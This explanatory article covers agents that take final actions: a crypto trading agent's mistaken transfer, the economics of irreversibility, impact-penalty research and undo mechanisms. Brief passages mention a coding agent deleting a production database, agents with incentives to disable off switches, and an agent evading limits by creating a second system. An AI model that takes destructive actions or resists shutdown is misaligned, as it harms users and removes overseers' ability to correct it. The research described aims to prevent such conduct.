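# Designing Autonomous Agents for Environments Where Actions Are Final

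## What makes an action final

An AI agent uses tools, accounts or wallets to edit files, send messages, change databases and make payments, whereas a chatbot only produces text. Some of these actions can't be undone, and people increasingly ask agents to take them. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (2026) gives signing blockchain transactions, writing to durable storage and controlling hardware as examples. Designers disagree about how much freedom an agent should have when some of its mistakes will be permanent. Their disagreement starts with what makes an action final, and an accident with a trading agent in February 2026 illustrates most of the issues.

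On 20 February Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, gave an agent named Lobstar Wilde a wallet holding $50,000 in SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain, and told it to turn the sum into $1 million. Strangers then created a token named after the agent and put 5% of the supply in its wallet. According to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*, the agent began sending small amounts of this token to people who asked it for help on X. On 22 February someone using the name treasure David asked for 4 SOL, worth roughly $300, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent instead sent its entire holding of the token, about 52.4 million units.

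Accounts of the cause differ. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, reported that the agent intended to send 52,439 tokens and sent a thousand times as many. ForkLog (2026) attributes that figure to another X user, who suspected that the agent had misread a raw number from an API. According to Pash, as SolanaFloor relates it, a crash had wiped the agent's conversation, so it no longer had a record that the wallet already held some 52 million tokens. In his account, the agent bought a small amount for the gift, checked its balance, mistook the whole balance for the new purchase and sent it. Pash's account is probably the better one because he ran the system.

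Reports also put the loss at between about $250,000 and $441,000. ForkLog, Sikder and Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*, all value the tokens at $250,000 when the agent sent them, and ForkLog values them at $440,000 after the price had risen. SolanaFloor gives $441,000 as the value at the time of the transfer. The agent mentioned a quarter of a million dollars in its own post that day, which favours the lower figure. Both figures multiply the number of tokens by a quoted price, but the market was too thin for anyone to sell that many at that price. The recipient sold them all within about fifteen minutes, reportedly for about $40,000.

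Nobody could reverse the transfer. A bank can sometimes stop or reverse a mistaken payment because it keeps the ledger that records it. A public blockchain has no such operator. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) explains that a blockchain's history is practically immutable because thousands of independent computers each hold a copy. Only the recipient could choose to return the tokens, and after the sale they belonged to buyers who had paid for them.

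### Restoration and compensation

Restoration returns the affected state to what it was before the action. Compensation is a second action, such as a refund, that offsets the first without erasing it. People use "undo" for both, which causes a lot of confusion.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the prior state in full. The user, meaning the person or firm on whose behalf the agent acts, must be able to write that state back without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. The Lobstar Wilde transfer met only the first condition. The blockchain held a perfect record of the wallet's earlier balance, but Pash had no power to write it back.

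Compensation is a weaker remedy than reversal because it offsets harm without undoing the action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message that follows an erroneous notification: the recipients have still read the notification, but they now know to ignore it. Money works in the same way. After a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database, the company's chief executive publicly promised a refund, which *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) cites as recourse by goodwill. Hua and colleagues add that the 2025 business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic cap liability at twelve months of fees, subject to exceptions, so compensation may fall well short of what the user lost. Compensation may also come from an unexpected source. Lobstar Wilde's wallet reportedly held more than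 $300,000 by the end of that weekend, largely from trading fees that the publicity brought in. This money offset much of the loss but did not undo the action that caused it.

Waghmare and Sufi's conditions are strict. Deleting a mailbox that a firm's administrator can recover would fail them, since the user needs another person's help, yet few people would call that deletion final. A more practical definition is that an action is irreversible when nobody the user can call on can restore the prior state for an amount of money and effort the user would accept. *Revisable by Design* (2026) instead calls an action irreversible only when it has no compensation, or none at a tolerable cost. On that definition, a mistaken purchase with a full refund is not irreversible. This is sensible for most purchases, but some losses cannot be fully compensated. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, the legal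 scholar Sunstein (2018) counts as irreparable those losses for which something can be done "but it is not enough". Losing the only copy of a research archive might be an example. It is safer to ask first whether the prior state can be restored and then, separately, whether compensation would be enough.

### Where finality comes from

An action can be final for technical reasons, when no available operation can undo it. Deleting a file that has no backup is an example. In STRIPS, a classical formal language for automated planning problems, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the initial state (*POLAR*, 2026). A blockchain transfer counts as reversible under this definition because the recipient can send the tokens back, but the sender cannot make the return transfer without the recipient's key.

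Much of the technical finality that agents encounter comes from smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold assets and transfer them when their conditions are met. Designers can also use them to delay finality through escrow, in which a third party or a program holds funds until stated conditions are met. Hua and colleagues use escrow to hold an agent provider's deposit, which goes to the user if a verifier confirms that the agent broke a promise.

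An action can also be final because the law forbids reversing it, even if the reversal would take only two database entries. Settlement finality is the point after which a transfer is legally or technically irrevocable and unconditional. Banks rely on it so that they can use the money they receive without worrying that a court will reopen the transfer if the sender goes bankrupt. Rules can also make payments reversible. Card networks, for example, chose to allow chargebacks, which reverse a card payment through the network after the cardholder disputes it. Two payments for the same goods may therefore differ in finality even though the computers behind them do much the same thing.

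The remaining source of finality is practical and the easiest to overlook. An action can be final because someone has already seen its result or relied on it. An agent may face no technical or legal obstacle to deleting a public message a minute after posting it, but the people who read it still know what it said. For this reason, Waghmare and Sufi, who sort tool calls into five classes of reversibility, put any intended disclosure to outsiders in the most severe class, even where the stored message can be deleted. Reliance can make an action hard to undo inside an organisation too. If a colleague goes on working in a file after an agent has wrongly edited it, restoring the saved copy removes the error but also destroys the colleague's work, which leaves the firm worse off than if it had left the error alone.

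These sources of finality often combine. The Lobstar Wilde transfer was technically final for Pash as soon as the network confirmed it, but one other person could have returned the tokens for about fifteen minutes, until they were sold. Buying the same number back on the market would have been possible in principle, but SolanaFloor later put the price at almost $550,000, and so large an order would probably have pushed it higher in a thin market.

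Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and POLAR describes research on the subject as having moved away from a yes-or-no criterion. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that people can often return damaged forests and polluted land to their earlier state, and that what matters is the cost. He also warns that the word "irreversible" can become meaningless, since time runs one way and even an afternoon of tennis cannot be recovered. Calling an action irreversible is useful only if one says which state matters, who could restore it and until when. For example, an administrator may hold a backup that the user cannot reach and that expires after thirty days. The administrator can reverse a deletion until the backup expires, after which the deletion is final.

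An agent's memory can also stop matching the state of the world. Revisable by Design distinguishes the agent's own context, which software can always roll back by deleting the latest part, from the changes the agent has made outside it. Restarting an agent from an earlier checkpoint restores only its context. The Lobstar Wilde crash was worse because it erased what the agent knew about the wallet and left the wallet unchanged. Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions, which draws on 108 blockchain operations by a deployed wallet agent, describes a related failure. The agent reports that a completed transaction has failed, and anyone who believes the report may well pay twice.

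### Why irreversibility matters apart from risk

Irreversibility often matters only because it makes a loss larger. The loss of a wisdom tooth is irreversible, as Sunstein remarks, but gives nobody a reason for special precautions. If permanence only ever made harms bigger, a designer could multiply the size of each possible loss by its probability, as in any risk assessment, and would not need to consider reversibility separately.

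Two economics papers from 1974 showed that that calculation would be incomplete. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, asked whether to preserve a redwood forest or open it to logging when its value is uncertain. Felling is permanent, whereas a preserved forest can still be logged later, and better information may arrive in the meantime. They concluded that the expected benefits of felling should be reduced to account for "the loss of options it entails". Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

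Irreversibility is distinct from risk. A planner who is indifferent to risk values a certain gain of 4 and a gamble that averages 4 equally. That planner may still hold back from a final action, because keeping the choice open makes it possible to respond to new information. Economists call the value of this flexibility option value or, in the environmental literature, quasi-option value.

Suppose an action gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 50 with probability 0.1. Waiting reduces the payoff by 1 but reveals which outcome would occur, and the agent then acts only if it would gain. Alternatively, suppose the agent acts at once but can undo the bad outcome, for a total loss of 2.

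| Policy | Good case (0.9) | Bad case (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once, no way back | +10 | −50 | 4 |
| Wait, then decide | +9 | −1 | 8 |
| Act at once, undo if it goes wrong | +10 | −2 | 8.8 |

Waiting is worth 8, twice the value of acting in the first row. A designer who looked only at that row would approve the action, since 4 is better than nothing. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment*, which works through a similar example with a forest and two time periods, defines quasi-option value as the value of waiting minus the best value available from committing immediately. Here that is 8 minus 4, or 4. In the last row, the agent errs exactly as often as in the first, and the error does the same damage before anyone repairs it. The only difference is that the action can be undone, which raises the value of acting from 4 to 8.8.

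The undo policy is better than waiting because waiting costs 1 every time, whereas undoing costs 2 one time in ten. In general, let *p* be the probability of the bad case, *L* the loss, *c* the cost of waiting and *u* the cost of undoing. Waiting is better than a final action when *c* is less than *pL*, which is 5 in the example. Acting with an undo is better than waiting when *pu* is less than *c*, which in the example is true for any *u* below 10.

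The argument holds only if waiting brings information, and this limit matters a good deal for software. If waiting reveals nothing, the agent pays 1 and then faces the same gamble, which leaves it with 3. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher's 1974 argument assumes "independent learning", in which information arrives with time whether or not anyone goes ahead. That may be true of forests, but a trader may learn how thin a market is only by selling into it. An agent about to make a payment seldom learns anything just by waiting ten minutes. Lobstar Wilde had checked its balance before the transfer and drawn the wrong conclusion, so a pause with nobody looking would only have delayed the transfer of the same 52.4 million tokens by ten minutes.

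Inaction can be irreversible too. Sunstein illustrates this with climate policy. Emissions linger for centuries, but money spent on cutting them can't be recovered either, so a rule against irreversible steps counts against both emitting and cutting emissions. Agents face this on a smaller scale when a payment deadline passes or a price moves. If the opportunity in the earlier example might disappear during the wait, waiting beats acting at once only if the probability that the opportunity survives exceeds five in nine.

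The result holds for all-or-nothing choices, but the case for delay does not hold in general when the decision is how much to commit and benefits do not rise in proportion to the commitment. An agent that can send a tenth of a payment first faces this kind of decision. The effect is also not always large. According to an OECD summary, a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions about what the forests were worth. For an agent, a poor estimate of the loss could easily matter more than neglecting option value.

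### Four views

Designers have proposed four ways of dealing with final actions, and each changes a different part of the example. The first is to train the agent to avoid irreversible actions, so that it seldom takes the gamble in the first row. The second is to make its actions reversible, which lowers *u*. The third is to hold actions for a check before they take effect, which adds *c*. The fourth is to leave actions final, accept that *L* will sometimes occur, and decide in advance who bears it. Supporters of these approaches disagree on three questions of fact. The first is whether anyone can recognise an irreversible action before it happens, since an action must be identified as irreversible before the agent can avoid it or a gate can hold it. The second is whether anyone can intervene in the time available while an action waits. The third is whether a right of reversal causes more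 loss than it prevents once people use it against honest recipients as well as to correct mistakes.

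## First view: train agents to avoid changes they cannot reverse

The first view is that agents should learn caution during training. Most of the research behind it uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and a program scores them with a reward function written by a designer. Side effects are changes the agent causes that its task did not require, and they come from what the designer leaves out of the reward function. If the function rewards the agent for carrying a box across a room but does not penalize it for breaking a vase in the way, the agent will learn to break the vase if that route is shorter.

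The designer could subtract points for a broken vase, but would then have to do the same for everything else in the room. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) relates this to the frame problem in classical AI, the problem of specifying everything an action does not change. Nobody can list every possible side effect, and a designer who adds a penalty after each accident will miss the accidents that have not happened yet. Supporters of the first view therefore want the agent to be generally reluctant to close off options, which would cover vases and databases without the designer having to list them.

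*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) gives a reason for singling out irreversible damage. It treats reward design as a repeated process in which designers write a reward function, watch what the agent does and correct the function. If a factory robot drives to the wrong place, the designers lose one round of this process. If it breaks expensive equipment, they can still correct the function, but the equipment may be lost. An agent that gives weight to option value tries to keep options open, which protects the designers' chance to fix their mistakes.

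Turner and his co-authors argue that an agent can protect a goal nobody has described to it because goals overlap. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that requires a clean floor, and a broken machine can't make any of its products. If most goals depend on the same things, an agent that stays able to pursue a varied set of goals will usually stay able to pursue the right one, even if the right one is not in the set. The whole approach depends on this empirical claim.

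### The penalty and its baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, put the idea in a general form. At each step the agent receives

*r* − *β* × *d*(*s*; *b*)

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state of the world and *b* is a baseline state with which to compare it. The deviation measure *d* is a number for how far *s* departs from *b*, and the weight *β* sets how much task reward one unit of deviation cancels. A formula of this kind is an impact measure.

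A penalty is more flexible than a ban. An agent that must never make its starting state unreachable can't make an omelette, because it would have to break eggs. An agent that is only penalized for irreversible changes would still break the eggs, because the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, but it would walk around a vase, because walking through it would save only a moment.

The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent began. This works badly wherever the world changes by itself. Krakovna and her co-authors tested it in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves one square at a time. The board represents a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer, who will eat it. The agent's task is only to reach a goal square. On a scale where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is taking the customer's food away, an agent with no penalty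 scored 0.8. With a starting-state baseline and either of the two more refined deviation measures described below, the agent scored 0, because the penalty gave it a reason to stop the customer from eating. Researchers call this fault interference.

The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to intervene. The problem with this baseline is that it can lead the agent to undo its own work, which is called offsetting. In another gridworld, the agent earns 50 points for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Since the vase breaks in the baseline world, the agent is penalized at every later step for the intact vase, and it can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt. Agents with several of the measures put it back.

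A stepwise inaction baseline compares the result of each action with what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on. The agent is penalized for each action only once, when it acts, and gains nothing by putting the vase back. But this comparison works only if doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash. Because the agent's actions are compared with that crash, it receives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) points out that such an agent might even conclude that letting go of the wheel is the least disruptive option. Doing nothing can be similarly harmful for a trading agent with a loan falling due.

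*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) concludes that tasks requiring continuous control need a baseline that experts have designed to be safe, and that nobody has a general way to produce one. This seems right, and it makes the penalty less useful than originally hoped, because a designer who must describe safe default behaviour for each task is again doing some of the work that the penalty was supposed to save.

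### Measuring lost options

The deviation measure needs to capture how much an action closes off. Let *R*(*x*; *y*) be the reachability of state *y* from state *x*. It is the expected value of *γ*ᴺ, where *N* is the number of steps on the agent's best route from *x* to *y* and *γ* is a discount factor no greater than 1. If *γ* is exactly 1, reachability is just the probability of ever getting there. If it is lower, distant states count as less reachable. The most direct measure of irreversibility is then unreachability:

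*d*(*s*; *b*) = 1 − *R*(*s*; *b*)

But this measure reaches its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent can't get back to the baseline, whether it has broken one vase or a hundred. An agent whose task requires one irreversible step therefore has no reason to avoid others.

Relative reachability, which Krakovna and her co-authors introduced in 2018, looks at every state the agent might want to reach and averages the losses:

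*d*(*s*; *b*) = average over all states *x* of max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

One example uses two vases that an agent can break but not mend. Each vase is either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. With *γ* = 1, each state is either reachable (1) or unreachable (0).

| State to reach | From both vases intact | After breaking the first | After breaking both |
|---|---|---|---|
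| Both intact | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the second broken | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both broken | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability penalty | 0 | 2/4 | 3/4 |

Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking both brings the penalty to 0.75, whereas unreachability would be 1 in either case. The penalty grows with the damage, but each additional broken vase adds less to it. The first adds 0.5 and the second 0.25, and in a room with three vases the third would add 0.125. An agent that has already done a lot of damage is therefore penalized little for doing more.

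The Box gridworld, from an earlier set of safety tests, shows how the measure changes an agent's route. The agent earns 50 points for reaching its goal and loses 1 point per move, and a box blocks its way. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays for good. It can instead take a slightly longer route and push the box to the right. It can push the box back from there, but it then ends up on the other side of the box, so it can't restore the exact starting state after either route.

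Before the push, the agent can still reach states with the box in many positions. Pushing the box into the corner reduces the reachability of every state with the box anywhere else from 1 to 0. Pushing it to the right also makes some states unreachable, including the starting state, but fewer. The average loss, *d*, is therefore larger for the corner, and multiplying by *β* converts the difference into points. The longer route is better once that difference exceeds the points lost to the extra moves. With an unreachability penalty, the agent takes the shorter route because unreachability is 1 for both. In the experiments, agents with an unreachability penalty scored 0 with every baseline, and agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

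Relative reachability gives every state equal importance, and calculating it requires comparing all pairs of states. Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and his co-authors proposed, replaces the states with a set of auxiliary goals. Let *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) be the most reward the agent could expect from auxiliary goal *i* if it took action *a* now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. The agent then maximises

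*r*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)| ÷ Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if it does nothing, and an action would change their values to 4 and 12. The differences are 6 and 2, which add up to 8, and the total under inaction is 20, so the penalty for the action is 8/20, or 0.4, times the weight *λ*.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent can pursue more goals while it is running than after someone has switched it off, so avoiding the switch is a gain. If only losses counted, the agent could avoid being switched off without penalty.

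Turner and colleagues compared the two measures in five gridworlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off switch, putting a rescued vase back on its belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Attainable utility preservation passed all five tests. Relative reachability, with an inaction baseline and a penalty only for losses, failed the switch and vase tests. This doesn't show that measuring attainable goals is better than measuring reachable states, because the researchers attribute the difference to the choice of baseline and to penalizing gains as well as losses. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with the same changes.

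The program generated the auxiliary goals at random, and none of them specified what the agent should leave alone. Even so, five were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate in the corner. This supports the claim that goals overlap, at least on a small board where a wedged crate affects almost everything the agent could do.

The future-tasks approach of 2020 starts from a reason why side effects matter, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. The agent therefore earns extra reward for remaining able to do an unknown next task, which consists of reaching a goal state drawn at random. In a deterministic world the extra reward is

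*β* × *D* × average over goal states of *γ*ⁿ

where *n* is the number of steps to the goal state, and *D* is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* otherwise. Returning to the starting state is just one of the possible future tasks, so the older idea of rewarding reversibility is a special case.

In this simple form the agent still interferes, since it can do more future tasks with the sushi if the customer doesn't eat it. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has done nothing since the beginning, and give credit for a future task only when both agents reach the goal. If the agent needs *n* steps and the reference agent needs *m*, the credit is the smaller of *γ*ⁿ and *γ*ᵐ. They proved that in a deterministic world this removes the incentive to interfere, and that it creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

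Another test used a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins that boxes are blocking. The coins vanish when collected, so the task itself is irreversible. An agent rewarded for reversibility left every box stuck in both the two-box and three-box versions, as did an agent without that reward. The future-tasks agent left none stuck in the two-box version, but its exact calculation ran out of memory with only three boxes. When a neural network approximated the calculation, the agent left an average of 0.53 boxes stuck in the two-box version and 1.04 in the three-box version.

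### SafeLife

Most of these boards have a few dozen states and one thing to damage. Wainwright and Eckersley built SafeLife as a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its eight neighbours are alive. The agent walks around the grid and earns points for building patterns in marked places or removing red cells. It earns nothing for green patterns, which are fragile and often in its way.

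To score side effects, a program runs each level forward with and without the agent and averages 1,000 successive states from each run. It then calculates how far green cells would have to move to turn one average into the other. Changes that would have happened anyway hardly affect the score. The designers warn against using this score in training, because an agent that learned to spare green cells in particular would not have solved the general problem.

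Agents trained only for points became competent within two million steps but remained destructive. Their side effects fell by 30 to 50% early on, as they learned to concentrate on the task, then stopped falling even as the agents became more efficient. Wainwright and Eckersley also tried a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. On boards where nothing changed by itself, one penalty setting gave a tolerable trade-off, although safety was still poor, and larger penalties led to inaction. On boards with spawners, which create new living cells at random, an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them alter the board, the same kind of interference as in the sushi restaurant.

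In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility preservation to SafeLife. SafeLife has billions of possible states, so they could not calculate exact values. Instead, they trained a neural network on 100,000 views from random exploration to compress each view of the board into a single number, and used this number as the only auxiliary goal. They then trained a second network for a million steps to estimate how well the agent could pursue that goal. After that, the agent trained with the penalty, whose weight rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1. They compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

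| SafeLife task | Side effects, as a share of the unpenalised agent's | Task reward compared with the unpenalised agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |
| Build patterns, many green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns among random spawners | 39% | 11% higher |

In these experiments, safety sometimes came without a loss of performance, which many people had assumed was unavoidable. The results still call for caution, because Turner and his co-authors tested the agents on their training levels, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to rise with the number of levels. The crude starting-state penalty also limited side effects better than attainable utility preservation in two of the three tasks without spawners, although it earned less reward. In tasks with spawners, it usually earned no reward.

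A single auxiliary goal also worked better than four or eight, which Turner and colleagues had not expected and could not explain. If the method works because goals overlap, adding more goals should give a better sample, as it had in the gridworlds. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the method than for this explanation of it.

These improvements are large if the aim is to reduce average damage, but they are less reassuring when actions are final. For example, an agent that emptied its users' wallets 39% as often as before would still be unusable.

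### Learning what can be undone

An agent can also learn directly which actions it can take back. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains two policies, or rules for choosing actions, together: a forward policy that attempts the task and a reset policy that tries to return the world to its starting condition. Before each forward action, the program checks the reset policy's estimate of how well it could recover afterwards. If the estimate is below a threshold, the program blocks the action and the reset policy takes over. When a successful reset is worth 1 and a failed one 0, this estimate is the probability that the reset would work.

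The aim was to save researchers from resetting a robot by hand whenever it got stuck. In a small gridworld, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated robot that pushed a puck needed half as many manual resets as one with standard training, though it learned somewhat more slowly. A simulated cheetah running near a cliff needed about a tenth as many and ended up performing better, since it spent less of its training stuck at the bottom.

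Those falls are also the weakness of the method. Early in training the reset policy's estimates are poor, so the agent learns where the cliff is partly by falling off it. Eysenbach and colleagues reduce the problem by training several estimators and, in the most cautious setting, blocking an action if any one of them predicts that the agent couldn't reset afterward. This is reasonable in a simulator, where falls do no damage, but an agent working on a customer's production database would need a copy to practise on.

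Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed in 2021 to estimate reversibility from the order of events, which requires no reset policy. For example, a broken vase never becomes intact again, so the intact state always comes first. *Learning to Undo* (2025) calculates reversibility from recordings of an agent's behaviour. It finds every pair of moments with state *x* at one and state *y* at the other, and computes the share of pairs in which *y* comes later. If the share is close to 1, a move from *x* to *y* is probably irreversible. If it is around 0.5, the world moves freely between the two. An action's score is the average of this share over the states it might lead to. The method needs no human labels or model of how the world works. A related method in *When to Ask for Help* (2022) trains a classifier to check whether the agent's current state is already irreversible.

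The order of recorded events does not always show which actions can be reversed. An agent that always archives messages after reading them, and never moves them back, will produce data in which archiving looks final, although one click would reverse it. This error only makes the agent too careful. A more serious problem is that a rare and disastrous action may not appear in the recordings at all.

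### Objections

All impact measures rely on the agent's predictions. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, stresses that an agent calculates both the baseline and the deviation from it using its own model of the world, which is bound to be wrong in places. If Pash's account of the Lobstar Wilde accident is right, an impact penalty would not have stopped the large transfer, because the agent was mistaken about its tokens and would have calculated the penalty for a small gift.

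Naiff and Goel's best reply is that designers can deliberately err towards overestimating impact, because an overestimate reduces performance somewhat, whereas an underestimate may let the agent destroy the database. This helps an agent that is unsure of its facts much more than one that is confident and wrong, as Lobstar Wilde seems to have been.

Predictions can also be too detailed. Lindner and his co-authors note that in a chaotic environment, almost any action eventually changes almost everything, including the weather, so an agent capable of predicting these changes would judge every action to have an enormous impact. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over outside disturbances, instead of comparing one predicted future with another, but in 2021 they knew of no working version.

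Designers must also decide which changes matter. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose controller pays a penalty for the total mass of waste it releases. The controller might choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of oxygen. No value of *λ* fixes this, because the penalty depends on mass and not toxicity. Attainable utility preservation partly addresses the problem, since designers can choose auxiliary goals that depend on clean air. Naiff and Goel add that people agree more readily on how big a change is than on whether it is good. Designers still have to choose what to measure, but the list may be much shorter than a list of every possible harm.

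The measures also count what the agent can do, which may differ from what its user can do. If an agent changes a password and locks the user out of an account, relative reachability with *γ* = 1 is zero as long as the agent can change the password back. Conversely, if an agent deletes a mailbox that only an administrator can recover, the measure treats the loss as permanent unless the agent's model includes the administrator. Both results are wrong under a practical definition of irreversibility, which depends on whom the user can call on for help.

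The weight on the penalty is hard to set. A designer can start with a high penalty, under which the agent does nothing, and lower it until the agent does its job, but Lindner and his co-authors warn that the useful range may be so narrow that one step down takes the agent from idle to dangerous. The range was comfortably wide in the gridworlds of Turner and his co-authors. But Krakovna and her co-authors chose *β* in 2018 by trying eight values from 0.1 to 300 and keeping the one that scored best on a performance measure that took side effects into account. This is a fair way to test whether any good setting exists, but a designer in the real world has no such score, and would not need an impact measure if one were available.

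Delayed effects are a particular problem for the stepwise baseline. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it lands, doing nothing on that step would not save it. The usual remedy is to simulate the future twice, once after the action and once after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both cases. This requires a good simulator and introduces new mistakes. For example, if an agent plans to jump, the simulation can't include its planned landing, because the agent stays idle after take-off in the simulation.

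Krakovna and her co-authors describe a subtler problem in their 2020 paper. An agent on its way to the shop opens the front door, and wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. The simulation penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whatever it does next, so the agent has no reason to close it. They recommend going back to the inaction baseline, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. But that baseline also made agents return rescued vases to the belt. Lindner and his co-authors draw the distinction that designers would need, which is that an agent should undo what it did as a means to its task, such as opening the door, but not the task's results. They suggest using a causal diagram to tell the two apart when a task has a clear goal state, but have no solution for tasks without one.

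Naiff and Goel summarise a last objection, from the researcher Stuart Armstrong, that limits on what an agent can do may not cover a second system that it creates or persuades to act for it. The problem mainly affects rules against gaining abilities, such as the one in attainable utility preservation. A penalty for losing abilities still applies, but an agent that has become powerful by other means could do a lot of damage without losing any.

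The reply is to measure the world instead of the agent. One proposal is to track a very large number of facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price on the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalise departures from their expected values no matter which system causes them. This largely answers the objection, but someone has to choose the facts, which brings back the question of what matters.

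### The idea in language-model agents

Nobody can list all the states that an agent built on a language model might reach, so designers can't apply the formulas above to it directly. But the model's training text contains a great deal about what people value and what they regret losing, which is information the gridworld agents lacked. In 2023, Naiff and Goel proposed using this information by asking people to rate the impact of a model's actions and training the model on their ratings, much as developers already train models on ratings of helpfulness. They warned that a model might learn to exploit gaps in the ratings.

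Developers can also state the preference in words, for example by instructing a model to be careful before it deletes anything it can't restore. This instruction needs no baseline, and the model's general knowledge replaces the deviation measure. However, designers can no longer set the strength of the reluctance as a number, and nobody can tell in advance how the model will weigh the instruction against an urgent task.

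*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the numerical penalty and applies attainable utility preservation more directly to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with a group of overseers, which may be smaller models or simple checks. Each overseer scores every action the agent proposes and also a conservative default, such as doing nothing. The penalty is the sum, across overseers, of the differences between the two scores, and the agent's program picks the action with the highest value after subtracting *λ* times the penalty. An overseer only needs to give a different score to an action that departs from the default in a way it can detect, so it doesn't have to identify the best action.

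The weight adjusts itself during use, which is a direct answer to the problem of setting it. After each action the program updates it by the rule

new *λ* = old *λ* + *η* × (loss − *α*)

where the loss runs from 0 for a harmless action to 1 for a harmful one, *α* is the rate of harm the user will tolerate and *η* is the size of the adjustment. With *α* at 0.05, one harmful action raises *λ* by 0.95*η* and each harmless one lowers it by 0.05*η*, so nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one. The long-run rate of harm therefore settles at or below one in twenty, provided that the default action is itself safe. Overman and Bayati proved a bound of this kind that holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. In tests on software repairs, weaker overseers held back a stronger agent that was working against them. In text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations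 while preserving the reward, and in both settings the rate of violations came close to the target.

A guaranteed rate is very useful for coding mistakes that someone can correct. It is less useful when actions are final, because the rule raises *λ* only after a loss has happened, and it limits how often losses occur but not how much money is lost each time. An agent that makes nineteen small payments correctly and then sends away everything in its wallet has met a target of one loss in twenty.

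## Second view: make agents' actions undoable

Supporters of the second view assume that agents will make mistakes however well developers train them. They therefore want safety to depend on undoing those mistakes, which can work even when the agent has completely misunderstood the situation. An impact penalty can't protect against such a misunderstanding, because the agent calculates the penalty from its own beliefs. A backup of yesterday's database is equally useful whether the agent deleted today's through a misreading, a bug or poor judgement, as long as the agent couldn't delete the backup too.

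Recovery also reduces the need for supervision. In the earlier worked example, an undo raised the value of acting from 4 to 8.8, although the agent erred just as often. In *STRATUS*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a group of agents that repairs faults in cloud services, and argue that engineers who approve each step can hardly keep up with such large systems. If failed repairs leave no lasting damage, operators can let an agent try ambitious repairs they would otherwise forbid.

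### Snapshots and delayed deletion

A snapshot is a copy of some state at one moment. A program saves a copy of whatever the agent is about to change and restores it if the change was a mistake. Version history is a series of snapshots that the user can choose from.

Restoring a whole system also erases everything other people have done since the snapshot, so it is often better to save only the objects the agent touches. STRATUS does this with a stack. Each time the agent changes something, a program adds an entry recording the command, the object and its previous state. To undo the changes, the program works from the newest entry back to the oldest. The order matters when the agent has changed the same object twice, because restoring the oldest copy first and the newest last would leave the first change in place.

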